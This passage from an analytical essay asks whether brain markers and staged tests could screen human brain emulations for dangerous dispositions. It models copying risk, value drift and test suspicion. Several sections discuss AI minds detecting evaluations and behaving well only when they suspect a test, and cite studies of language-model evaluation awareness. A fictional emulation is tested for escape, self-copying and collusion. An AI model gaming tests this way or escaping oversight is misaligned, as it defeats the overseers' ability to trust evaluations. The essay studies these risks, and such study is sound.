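where p₁ is how often members of the group yield to the first kind of temptation, w₁ is the share of all their temptations that are of that kind, and so on for the other kinds. The shares add up to 1. The p's describe the people and the w's describe the setting. Transport is easy if the p's stay the same, because someone who knows the new w's can recalculate the rate.

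In this invented example, people with a certain marker yield to impulsive temptations, such as hitting someone who has insulted them, 30% of the time. Other people yield 10% of the time. The marked people are too impatient for elaborate schemes, so they yield to the temptation of planned fraud only 4% of the time, compared with 8% for the others. In ordinary life, 90% of the temptations are impulsive and the rest are for planned fraud. Overall, the marked people yield 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 4% = 27.4% of the time, and the others yield 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 8% = 9.8% of the time.

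| Share of temptations that are impulsive | Marked people offend | Others offend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (ordinary life) | 27.4% | 9.8% | 2.8 |
| 17% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 1.0 |
| 5% (emulation) | 5.3% | 8.1% | 0.65 |

The marker appears to work very well in ordinary life, but among emulations, for whom only 5% of temptations are impulsive, it flags the safer people. This reversal occurs when fewer than one in six temptations are impulsive, even though each emulation responds to each kind of temptation exactly as its original would have.

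The premises of the argument that markers carry over could therefore all be true and its conclusion still be false in practice. The marker indicates one part of the person's disposition, a readiness to lash out. The emulation inherits this readiness but has few occasions to act on it.

Counting offences also gives a shove the same weight as a pension fraud. Suppose, in the same example, each planned fraud does fifty times the harm of an impulsive offence. Even in ordinary life, the marked people would then do slightly less harm per temptation than the others (0.47 units compared with 0.49). Researchers who used rearrest as their outcome would still report that the marked people were nearly three times as dangerous.

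The calculation leaves out temptations that no human has faced. An emulation might have the chance to run an unauthorised copy of itself, or might expect to be deleted if it reports its own mistake. Nobody has measured p for either. If such temptations made up half of the total, the marker's direction could depend entirely on them. Running faster than the outside world would also change the mix of temptations.

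### Traits and situations

The formula also assumes that people keep the same p's when they move to a new setting. Psychologists have argued about a similar assumption for a century. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at games and at home. A child who cheated on one test was only a little more likely to be dishonest in another situation, and the average correlation between different tests of honesty was about 0.23. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed this and much other work and argued that personality measures seldom correlate above 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. The situationist case rests mainly on these low correlations. If honesty in the classroom hardly predicts honesty in the playground, a person's honesty before emulation should tell us even less about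 their honesty afterwards.

One reply is that single acts are a poor test of a lasting disposition. If single acts correlate at r, the average of k acts correlates with the average of k others at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and k = 10, the formula gives 0.75. A small difference in dishonesty on each occasion becomes a clear difference over many. An emulation would act many times in ten years, so this is somewhat reassuring to screeners who care about its average conduct, but much less so to those worried about a single catastrophic act. The formula also assumes that both sets of acts come from the same range of situations, and emulation would change that range.

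Mischel later developed another reply with Yuichi Shoda. They and their colleagues observed children at a summer camp and found that each child had a fairly stable pattern of reactions. One boy might become aggressive whenever an adult warned him but not when another child teased him, while a second boy did the opposite. The two boys might still be equally aggressive on average. These patterns have the form "if this happens, she does that", so a person can behave very differently in two settings while the pattern stays the same.

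This supports the idea that an emulation inherits a disposition, though it also makes screening harder. The applicant's pattern might survive emulation intact, but a resting heart rate or a cortical area is a single number and cannot describe a pattern. Screeners would need to know what she does if nobody checks her work, if a superior orders something dishonest, and if she can profit at a stranger's expense. Even a complete list of these responses would cover only situations that she, or someone like her, had been in.

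Real offenders show some consistency across settings. *Rule-violating behaviour in white-collar offenders* (van Onna, van der Geest and Denkers, 2020) compared 637 people who had committed fraud through their work with 1,809 matched controls. The offenders, including those in positions of high trust, also broke income tax and traffic rules significantly more often. Work, tax and driving have little in common except that each has rules, so the result suggests that a general readiness to break rules carries over from one to another. Traffic offences seem especially useful evidence because a firm's culture can't explain them.

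Going online is perhaps the closest people come to a change of setting that removes the body. Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen found in eight studies of political discussion, published in 2022, that the people who were hostile online were largely the same people who were hostile face to face, contrary to the common belief that anonymity turns decent citizens into trolls. Much of the evidence is self-reported. The participants also still had bodies, jobs and neighbours, so going online changed their circumstances much less than emulation would.

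Evidence on statistical prediction is less reassuring. In 2024 Adam Chekroud and colleagues trained models to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. The models did well on patients from the trial that supplied the training data, but no better than chance on patients from other trials, even though all the patients had the same diagnosis and the trials tested similar treatments. Pooling several trials did not help. The models predicted recovery from illness, not crime, but neuroprediction uses the same method, and their performance fell far more than FoVOx's did in a new group.

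Personality traits and situations seem to matter about equally in laboratory studies of misconduct. *Corruption, Fast or Slow?*, which reports an experiment with 146 students playing a corruption game, cites two meta-analyses. One found a correlation of 0.25 between Machiavellianism and unethical choices in the laboratory. The other found that experiments manipulating leadership had an average effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.30, though not specifically on corruption. On those figures, screening for character and appointing decent supervisors would have effects of similar size.

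*Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime* (Dote-Pardo, Severino-González and colleagues, 2026), a much broader review covering 107 studies published between 1975 and 2026, gives a similar picture. The most frequently studied mechanisms were ways of excusing oneself, such as rationalisation and moral disengagement (switching off one's usual moral objections), and traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. Weak governance amplified these mechanisms and strong monitoring weakened them. How often researchers study a mechanism does not show how powerful it is, and Dote-Pardo and colleagues consider it unsettled whether traits and biases work together or separately.

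The "fraud triangle" explains fraud by pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. All three could be unusually strong for an emulation. Its employer might threaten to stop paying for its hardware, it might have access to every file in the company, and it could tell itself that deleting another emulation's backup hurts nobody. A marker measured in the applicant would not measure pressure or opportunity. At best it would indicate how easily she rationalises wrongdoing, and nobody seems to have looked for a biological marker of that.

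### Power

An emulation that works quickly and has access to important systems could have more power than almost any living person. The proverb that power corrupts is a situationist claim, since it implies that most people would behave badly in such a position.

Althaus and Baumann offer historical evidence on the other side. Juan Carlos I of Spain, Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew all rose to power within rather autocratic regimes, yet enacted relatively beneficial policies, unlike Stalin or Mao. If leaders with similar power behaved so differently, character probably played a part. But their circumstances also differed in many other ways. Nobody scored these men on a personality test before they took office, and Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that people may see malevolence more readily in leaders who have done great harm.

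There is some evidence that power changes what a biological marker means. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of research on how power affects behaviour, reports that power interacts with testosterone in predicting corruption. "Interacts" has a precise sense here. In the usual model,

corruption = a + b × power + c × testosterone + d × (power × testosterone)

An extra unit of testosterone then adds c + d × power to the predicted corruption. If c is near zero and d is positive, testosterone predicts almost nothing in people without power, but its predicted effect grows as power increases. Researchers studying ordinary volunteers would therefore wrongly dismiss the marker, though it might be useful in a study of politicians.

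*No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a large study of young adults, found that testosterone in participants' hair was unrelated to how much they contributed to a shared pot or gave away in a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide some money. The standardised coefficient for the dictator game was −0.01. Testosterone may not matter much. Alternatively, dividing a small sum of money may not be much like holding power, and in that case the null result is compatible with the interaction.

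Inoue, Takahashi and colleagues reported in *Testosterone promotes either dominance or submissiveness in the Ultimatum Game* (2017) that the hormone's effect could even reverse depending on the player's social rank. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If rank also reversed the hormone's effect on corruption, a reading taken while the applicant was a junior employee could have the opposite meaning once her emulation was giving the orders. This reversal would come from a change in the p's themselves, not in the mix of temptations as in the invented example, so knowing the new mix would not be enough to correct the prediction.

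### Who would volunteer

Incentives would also affect who applies. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) asked 1,007 English-speaking adults to read a story in which a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his mind to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants then judged whether he had acted morally and whether he deserved punishment, among other things.

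Approval correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism and at 0.15 with psychopathy, and not at all with narcissism. The researchers had predicted that psychopathy would matter, but its association with approval was weak and disappeared when they made small changes to their statistical model. They replaced it with Machiavellianism, which still predicted approval after they accounted for utilitarian moral views and sexual disgust. They chose this second analysis after seeing the data, so it needs repeating on new people. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that psychopathy involves a need for immediate gratification, whereas a technology that brings power in the long term appeals to people who plan.

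A correlation of 0.18 explains only about 3% of the variation in approval, but it could matter more if only the keenest people applied. Suppose that eagerness to be emulated correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, that both followed bell curves, and that the most eager 1% of the population volunteered. The average volunteer would be about half a standard deviation more Machiavellian than the average person, and the most Machiavellian 1% of the population would make up about 3% of the volunteers.

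That calculation goes well beyond the study, which measured approval of somebody else's upload. A person may think the scientist did nothing wrong without wanting to be uploaded. Who applied would also depend on the terms. A laboratory that offered a dangerous procedure and ten years of work would attract different people from one that offered immortality and influence. But if the association does hold for volunteers, the trait most likely to be overrepresented among them is one that was rarely measured in the research on violence and psychopathy that produced the markers.

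### Testing the markers on other kinds of wrongdoing

Researchers could get a first answer cheaply from the Swedish conscription registers. They could look at fraud, embezzlement and tax crime separately from other crimes, and only among men whose jobs gave them access to other people's money, because we learn little about who would embezzle from men who never had the chance. Even if only one in 200 of the roughly 710,000 men had a fraud conviction, there would be about 3,500 cases before restricting the sample by job. If a slow pulse predicted violence but not fraud, or predicted less fraud than average, screeners should stop using it for emulations.

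Convictions would still miss successful fraudsters. A better test would record brain and bodily markers in a large group of people and then give each of them many real temptations, with money at stake and no obvious observer. Some temptations would invite impulsive wrongdoing and some would require planning. Some participants would also receive power over others. Researchers would estimate each p for marked and unmarked people, use the formula to predict which group would behave worse under a very different mix of temptations, and publish the prediction before running that part of the experiment.

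Screeners could adjust a marker for an emulation's expected temptations if the predictions came true, but not if people's p's shifted whenever the setting changed. Detecting a difference as small as 4% versus 8% would take about 550 people per group if each person faced one temptation, and fewer if each faced several. The experiment could not offer anyone the chance to copy themselves, so researchers would have to wait for the first emulations to test that temptation.

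## Copying, change over time and tests on copies

Some emulations would be tempted to copy themselves, but copying would also be the usual way for employers to expand their workforce. A laboratory that clears one applicant may therefore, in effect, be hiring a thousand copies of that applicant.

### One mistake, a thousand times over

Suppose that a person who passes a screen still has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Among 1,000 different people who pass, about 20 will be dangerous, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4. If the laboratory instead clears one person and makes 1,000 copies, the expected number is still 20. But the copies start out identical, so at first there is a 98% chance that none of them is dangerous and a 2% chance that all of them are. The standard deviation is then 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or about 140.

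The screen is equally valid in both cases, but whether it is good enough depends on how many dangerous workers it would take to cause the harm.

| Workforce of 1,000 | Chance of at least 1 dangerous worker | Chance of at least 100 | Chance of at least 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different people | Almost 100% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10 people, 100 copies of each | 18% | 18% | Less than one in a million |
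| 1 person, 1,000 copies | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Copying one person is by far the safest choice if any single worker could leak the company's secrets, but the most dangerous if a takeover would need half the workforce. In the takeover case, copying ten people is far safer than copying one. Losses from petty fraud add up, so only the average matters and the three workforces are equally risky.

Copying also makes misconduct more informative. An employer who catches one of 1,000 copies embezzling has good reason to pause them all, whereas catching one of 1,000 strangers reveals little about the rest. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) suggests that lenders could refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted on a loan. That would give copies a reason to watch each other.

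How closely the copies' conduct matches depends on their surroundings. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, considers deterministic emulations that receive exactly the same inputs, down to the same list of random numbers. They live exactly the same life. Working copies would have different tasks and colleagues, so they would diverge. If ρ is the correlation between one copy's being dangerous and another's, the number of dangerous copies among n has

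variance = n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where p is the chance that any one copy is dangerous. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.02, a ρ of 1 gives the standard deviation of 140 and a ρ of 0 gives the 4. At ρ = 0.5 it is still 99, and at ρ = 0.1 it is 44, ten times the figure for strangers. Copies would have to grow very far apart before a laboratory could treat them as separate people.

Divergence can also raise p. Suppose the original was harmless, but each of its 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of becoming dangerous over ten years. The laboratory should then expect about ten dangerous copies, and it is almost certain to have at least one.

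Hanson thinks copies might diverge on purpose. He says identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, and infers that somebody with a million copies would try even harder to be different, including in values. His claim about twins is doubtful, because Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported in 1990 that identical twins reared apart were about as alike in personality as those reared together.

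### How long a reading stays informative

The applicant's test results describe her emulation's starting state. Its later states depend partly on its experiences and partly on the rules by which its synapses change.

These rules are hard to establish, and slightly wrong ones could affect an emulation like long exposure to a drug. Researchers have mostly worked out the rules from artificial stimulation in the laboratory and do not know how well they describe ordinary brain activity.

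*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) illustrates how much small molecular differences can matter with a common variant of the COMT gene, which is associated with better working memory. The gene's enzyme breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. An emulation that cleared dopamine a little too slowly might learn too strongly from rewards. After a few years it could be reckless with money but still have the applicant's memories, opinions and sense of humour, and her old friends would still recognise her.

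An error shared by all emulations would not necessarily invalidate the markers. If the same faulty rule made every emulation equally more irritable, the calmer candidates would still become the calmer emulations. The markers would fail if the error affected people differently, for example by making anxious people aggressive and leaving everyone else unchanged.

Ordinary experience can also reorder people. In a simple model, a marker that correlates at r₀ with the starting disposition correlates with the disposition t subjective years later at

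r(t) = r₀ × sᵗ

where s is the correlation between the disposition in one year and the next. Take r₀ = 0.3 and s = 0.97. After ten subjective years the correlation is 0.22. An emulation at five times human speed lives fifty subjective years in ten years of clock time, which brings the correlation down to 0.07. At the applicant's hundredfold speed it lives a thousand, and the correlation is effectively zero. The model is probably too pessimistic about long periods, since the stability of human personality seems to level off instead of falling steadily towards zero. But nobody has data on a person who has lived for a thousand years.

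The changes might be for the better. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies standard economics and social science to an imagined society of emulations. Hanson expects most of them to have a subjective age of fifty or more, and expects these older emulations to lie less, commit less crime and be more agreeable. This fits the steep fall in rearrest with age among released prisoners, provided that the emulation reproduces whatever makes older people calmer.

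Employers could also undo changes in an emulation by restoring a saved state. In Hanson's imagined economy, short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. An emulation makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires by the end of that day. Tests of the saved state would be at most a day out of date for a spur copied from it.

The drawback is that what a spur has learned is lost when it ends. *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's reply to Shulman's proposal to replace copies before their values drift, points out that there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned into one mind. Finding and removing differences in their values could also be expensive. An employer would have to choose between workers who can learn from long experience and workers whose test results stay current.

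### Checking an emulation against its original

Linssen and Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation devoted to emulation, propose a battery of tests to show whether an emulation matches the person it came from. Some would examine the network's activity, including how often neurons fire, how long they pause between spikes and how closely groups of them synchronise. These tests can reveal technical faults, such as neurons firing together artificially because the simulation's time steps are too large.

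Other tests would compare behaviour. The original and the emulation could solve the same planning puzzles, sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and recall private memories. They could also take tests of social understanding and willingness to help others. The emulation's profile should match the original's, including any weaknesses, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic.

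By the same logic, the emulation of a callous person should be callous. If an emulation got a perfect result on this battery, screeners could rely on what they knew about the original, good or bad.

Only a large change between the original and the emulation would show up clearly. Suppose that scores on a callousness questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 20% of the variation is noise. If the original and the emulation each take it once, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2 × 0.2), or 6.3, so differences of up to about 12 points could be chance. Testing the emulation many times in different saved states could reduce this threshold to about 9 points. Reducing it further would require more tests of the original, which have to take place before the scan, so the applicant should take the whole battery several times while she is alive.

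Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient. They expect personality, needs and goals to shift after a person leaves their biological body, and suggest testing immediately after the upload, before such changes confuse the comparison. Early testing is sensible for detecting errors in the model, but screeners would also need to repeat the tests later to detect those changes.

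### Which emulations multiply

The population of emulations could change even if no individual emulation did. Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer willing to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. If nobody stops her, she keeps making copies until wages fall to the lowest she will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those who remain are copies of her. Such a market would favor capable people willing to work for very little. Investors would speed up this selection by looking for candidates with the most extreme and pliable values.

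Screening sets the starting mix of dispositions, and competition then changes it. If dangerous lineages (an original's copies and their copies) multiply by a factor w_d in each round of copying and harmless ones by w_h, then after n rounds

odds(n) = odds(0) × (w_d / w_h)ⁿ

where the odds are the number of dangerous emulations divided by the number of harmless ones. Suppose that 2% are dangerous at first and that they multiply 10% faster, perhaps because they cut corners that customers don't notice. They become the majority after 41 rounds. A screen four times as good, which let through only 0.5%, would delay this until round 56. But if dangerous lineages multiplied 10% more slowly, their share would fall from 2% to about 0.03% in 41 rounds without any further screening.

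So whether an antisocial disposition brings a small commercial advantage or a small disadvantage could matter more than a large improvement in the markers. It is unclear which to expect. Hanson predicts that the most productive emulations will tend to be conscientious and agreeable, which is reassuring. But he also expects emulations, like people who gain and keep power today, to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less, which would suit a manipulator. Shulman warns that fierce competition could force the adoption of alterations that raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or changed values.

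Regulators could weaken this process without a biological marker, either by limiting copying or by making owners pay for harm their emulations do, so that cutting corners is no longer profitable.

### Watching a copy choose

Besides comparing two copies, as in the bookkeeper example, operators could restore a saved state, offer the copy a bribe, record what it does, and repeat the test from the same state with a larger bribe. Unlike the copy, a participant in biological research who has refused one bribe remembers refusing it when offered the next.

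Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a thorough version of such testing in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company starts with averages of their brains and adjusts the model by trial and error until, after the equivalent of millions of years of processing, Emma can think coherently. She has no single original who could have been screened in advance, so the company has to test her to find out what she is like.

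OpenMind secretly places Emma in virtual situations that set her interests against humanity's, to discover her final values. It often deceives her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, where she seems to have chances to copy herself, rewrite her goals or kill her enemies. If she makes the wrong choice, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. Later they expose her to betrayal, exclusion and bereavement, because good values might not survive misery, and at first hers do not always survive it. In the last stage, which takes about ten billion subjective years, they put many copies of her together and watch whether the copies collude.

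Despite its length, the testing has a serious weakness as evidence, because OpenMind keeps adjusting Emma until she passes. An adjustment might remove a bad motive, or it might only teach her to behave when she seems to have escaped. If these outcomes were equally likely, half of the versions that finally passed would still be dangerous. Operators could partly avoid this by reserving some tests and never adjusting an emulation in response to them.

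Even without adjustments, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about rare failures. If a copy resists a temptation in all of 1,000 varied trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 copies that each faced a similar temptation once a day would produce about three failures a day.

Long histories are also hard to test. Twenty events that could each go either way, such as a promotion or a quarrel, make more than a million possible histories, and running a copy through even one would be very expensive.

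Small differences between the test and the world might also grow. Michael London and colleagues found in 2010 that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. No staged test could predict every spike of a later life. But London and colleagues concluded that a brain this sensitive has to rely on signals that survive such noise, mainly firing rates. The applicant's honesty presumably doesn't depend on a single spike, so staged tests could still estimate how often she steals, even if they couldn't predict when.

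### Whether the copy would suspect a test

A copy that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Let q be the chance, in the copy's own estimate, that a situation is staged. If stealing would gain it B in reality, and being caught in a test would cost it C, a purely selfish copy steals when

(1 − q)B > qC

Suppose that B is twice C. A copy that puts q at 0.9 during the test will not steal, because 0.1 × 2 is less than 0.9, so it passes. If it then puts q at 0.2 when a real opportunity arrives, it will steal from its employer, because 0.8 × 2 is more than 0.2.

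Suspicion can also make a copy seem more antisocial than it is. A copy that is sure nothing is real might steal out of curiosity, as honest people do in video games.

The best evidence on whether artificial minds recognise tests comes from language models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where the AUC is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which AUCs reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks that the models carried out as agents.

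These figures measure what models can do when asked directly. A model might not consider the question during an ordinary task, but some do so without prompting. Li and colleagues report that the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, often recognised the precise purpose of a test.

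A subject that doesn't mention being tested may still know that it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with AUCs above 0.7. It treats what a model represents internally and what it says as separate things to measure.

Reassuring an emulation that it is not being tested might not help much. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained so that a particular output reveals its sensitivity to being tested. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the output. Telling it that it was in real use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a model in real use. An emulation could reason in the same way, or it might not believe what it was told.

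A human emulation that knew its situation would have at least as much reason to be suspicious. The applicant's last memory is of lying down for a procedure that destroys the brain. If she wakes up, she can infer that she is probably an emulation and that somebody controls everything she sees. She also knows that the laboratory was worried about her character, and she can compare her simulated surroundings with forty years of real life.

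Thorough testing gives a copy even more reason to suspect a test. If operators stage a temptation 1,000 times for every time it really occurs, a copy that knows this and sees no other clues should put the odds of a test at 1,000 to 1. Hanson sees this suspicion as useful. He imagines emulations that agree to occasional simulations they cannot tell from reality, and that are especially loyal in unusual situations because they suspect a simulation. The suspicion would deter disloyalty even if it made the tests useless for learning about character, but only until an emulation found a reliable sign that it was in the real world.

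Operators can erase a suspicious copy's memory of every previous test, which gives them one advantage. They could also use dull tests, such as an expenses form with a small error in the copy's favour, placed among 500 genuine forms. This would probably arouse far less suspicion than a sudden chance to seize control of the company's servers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes the same difficulty with language models. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so a model could reasonably suspect that any such task is a test. Staged tests are therefore likely to be most convincing for minor dishonesty and least convincing for the catastrophic acts that screeners most fear.

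### Whether the tests would wrong the copy

If an emulation is conscious, running a convincing test on it means deceiving a person. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, including deceiving her, keeping her under constant surveillance, making her suffer and destroying copies of her.

Bradley and Saad answer two defences of OpenMind's treatment of Emma. The first is that Emma might be dangerous. They reply that many of the destroyed copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and that OpenMind created the danger itself. The second is that the company could make up for the harm by giving Emma plenty of pleasure. They reply that later kindness does not generally cancel a wrong, and that pleasure given to one copy cannot compensate another that no longer exists.

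The applicant is better off than Emma in one respect, because she could agree to staged tests before the scan. But her agreement may not bind a copy that wakes up and objects. Consent also makes the tests less informative, since someone who has agreed to hidden tests will look out for them.

People disagree about how bad it is to delete a copy after a test. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting an afternoon. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that she dies. But the survey's case differs from deleting a test copy, because the rebuilt person carries on, while nobody is left who remembers what happened to the deleted copy.

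Kent asks whether living the same life N times has N times the value of living it once. A similar question is whether repeating a test exactly N times causes N times the suffering. In practice, operators would gain nothing from exact repetition, so they would vary the tests, and each copy would suffer something different.

### Checking staged tests against later conduct

OpenAI has tried a similar forecast on language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these predicted rates with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the outcomes.

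Across several releases, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional test using difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods could assess. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4 the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It also predicted that a form of cheating called "calculator hacking" would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, when the actual figure was 35.2.

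Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for staged tests, though an emulation's environment would be much harder to reproduce than a chat window. They also predicted only single replies from models whose internal settings stayed fixed, whereas an emulation would keep learning for years.

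A comparable study of emulations would need many originals. If the correlation between copies of one person is ρ, n copies provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) unrelated people. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand copies provide about as much information as two unrelated people. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between test failures and later misconduct, researchers would need about 85 originals, as in the mouse study proposed earlier.

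Researchers would give some copies of each person staged tests, record how strongly each copy suspected it was being tested, and publish predictions. Other copies of the same people would then do real jobs, and the researchers would record their misconduct after a month, a year and ten years of subjective time, without adjusting the copies. If the test results predicted misconduct after a year but not after ten, operators would need to repeat the tests or restore the workers to an earlier state. If copies that suspected a test behaved well in it but their counterparts in real jobs did not, the tests would be measuring caution, and operators could not rely on them.

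## Whether complete access to a brain would give better predictors

A copy that suspects a test can choose to behave well but can't easily control how its neurons respond to a bribe, which is a reason to look for predictors inside the brain as well as in staged tests. With full state access, operators could measure the cingulate's response to a mistake without a scanner, along with many things that no scanner detects. Whether these measurements would predict conduct better than the existing markers depends on why those markers predict so poorly.

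### Four reasons why prediction is weak

Suppose researchers scan men before they leave prison and find only a weak relation between their brain responses and rearrest. The table lists four possible reasons, which can all apply at once.

| Reason | Example from a prison study | Would full state access remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the marker | The same man's brain response differs from one scan to the next | Mostly |
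| Noise in the outcome record | The police miss some of his offences | No, though a log of an emulation's actions would help |
| Relevant variables that nobody measured | The scan does not show how long he stays angry | Only if researchers can find them among everything else |
| Events outside the person | An old friend offers him a job, or a gun | No |

### What noise costs

If a brain measure has a reliability of 0.40, 60% of its variation is noise, from things like a bad night's sleep or a movement of the head. Random noise in either measurement pulls a correlation towards zero. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, give the standard formula:

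observed r = true r × √(marker reliability × outcome reliability)

If a marker's observed correlation with offending is 0.20, and the reliability is 0.40 for the marker and 0.70 for the outcome, measuring the marker perfectly would raise the correlation to 0.20 / √0.40, or 0.32. Measuring the outcome perfectly as well would raise it to 0.20 / √(0.40 × 0.70), or 0.38. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, would rise from 4% to 10% and then to 14%. If half of the people offended and marker scores followed a bell curve among both offenders and non-offenders, the AUC would rise from 0.61 to 0.68 and then to 0.72. A marker that looked nearly useless would then predict about as well as FoVOx, the register-based risk tool, did in a new group of people.

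The correlation of 0.20 and the outcome reliability of 0.70 are only illustrative, but a marker reliability of 0.40 is realistic for brain activity during a task. Elliott and colleagues collected experiments in which people did the same task in a scanner twice. Reliability averaged 0.397 across the 77 sets of results that included every figure calculated, and 0.705 across the 13 that included only figures above some threshold. Elliott and colleagues also used up-to-date methods to test 11 common tasks on 65 people. The reliability of the response in each task's target brain region ranged from 0.067 to 0.485.

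*The YOUth cohort study* reports somewhat better figures for a task that, like the one in the prison studies, tests inhibition. Two measures of brain activity had average reliabilities of 0.44 and 0.52. But people's behaviour on the same task had a reliability of 0.85, so their performance would have been a better way to tell them apart than their scans.

More precise measurement would improve predictions from brain structure much less. Elliott and colleagues found an average reliability of about 0.94 for the surface area of individual cortical regions. Radecki and colleagues explained 8% of the variation in callousness scores with surface area, and dividing by the reliability to correct for noise in the marker raises this to about 8.5%. An exact map of the applicant's cortex would hardly improve on an MRI scan if it were used only to measure surface area.

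Some of the noise in a task scan comes from the instrument, and full state access would remove it completely. The rest comes from the brain, which is tired on one day and alert on another. Even an exact reading would reflect the brain's condition that day, so operators would have to average over states saved on different days. Researchers could similarly average repeated scans of living people. By the formula given earlier for averaging repeated acts, ten scans with a reliability of 0.40 each have a combined reliability of 10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or 0.87. That would raise the explained variation in the example from 4% to 8.7%, when perfect measurement of the marker would give 10%. Most of the benefit of perfect measurement is therefore available without an emulation. An emulation's advantage is that a restored copy can repeat the task without getting used to it, as a living person would.

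Noise in the outcome similarly makes predictions less accurate. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, took traits that brain connectivity predicted fairly well and added random noise to people's scores. When the reliability of a cognitive score fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, the explained variation fell from 23% to 12%, whereas the formula alone would predict a loss of only a third. Models also learn less well from noisy outcomes, which may explain some of the additional loss. More reliable outcome data can make up for having fewer participants. When Gell and colleagues predicted age, data from 652 people with a reliability of 0.81 gave about the same accuracy as data from 4,450 people with a reliability of 0.49.

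An employer could log everything an emulation does, which no police force can do for a released prisoner. Reviewers would still have to decide which of the logged acts were wrong, and they might disagree about whether an email was misleading. The log also would not show whether an emulation would betray its employer in circumstances that never arose.

Correcting for noise can't make every marker useful. Among the new men in Allen's study, cingulate activity had no detectable relation to felony rearrest over four years. The correction leaves a correlation of zero at zero, and it can't reverse one that has the wrong sign. It also deals only with random error. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another year after year, arrest records can be very consistent and still misleading about who offends.

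Even if both measurements were perfect, 86% of the variation in the example would remain unexplained. Any further improvement would have to come from new variables or from knowing what happens to the person.

### Neurons that track aggression in mice

Researchers can already record from many single neurons in a living mouse, so mice can be used to test what better access might bring. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo et al., 2023) analysed recordings from part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that governs innate behaviour. Stimulating certain neurons there makes mice attack, yet few of those neurons are active specifically during attacks. Nair and colleagues fitted a model that reduced the activity of all the recorded neurons to seven or eight underlying quantities. One of these rose slowly as an encounter between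 males escalated from sniffing to mounting to attack, and stayed high during the pauses. None of the others could be used to distinguish aggressive behaviour from sniffing better than chance.

The slow quantity behaves roughly like this:

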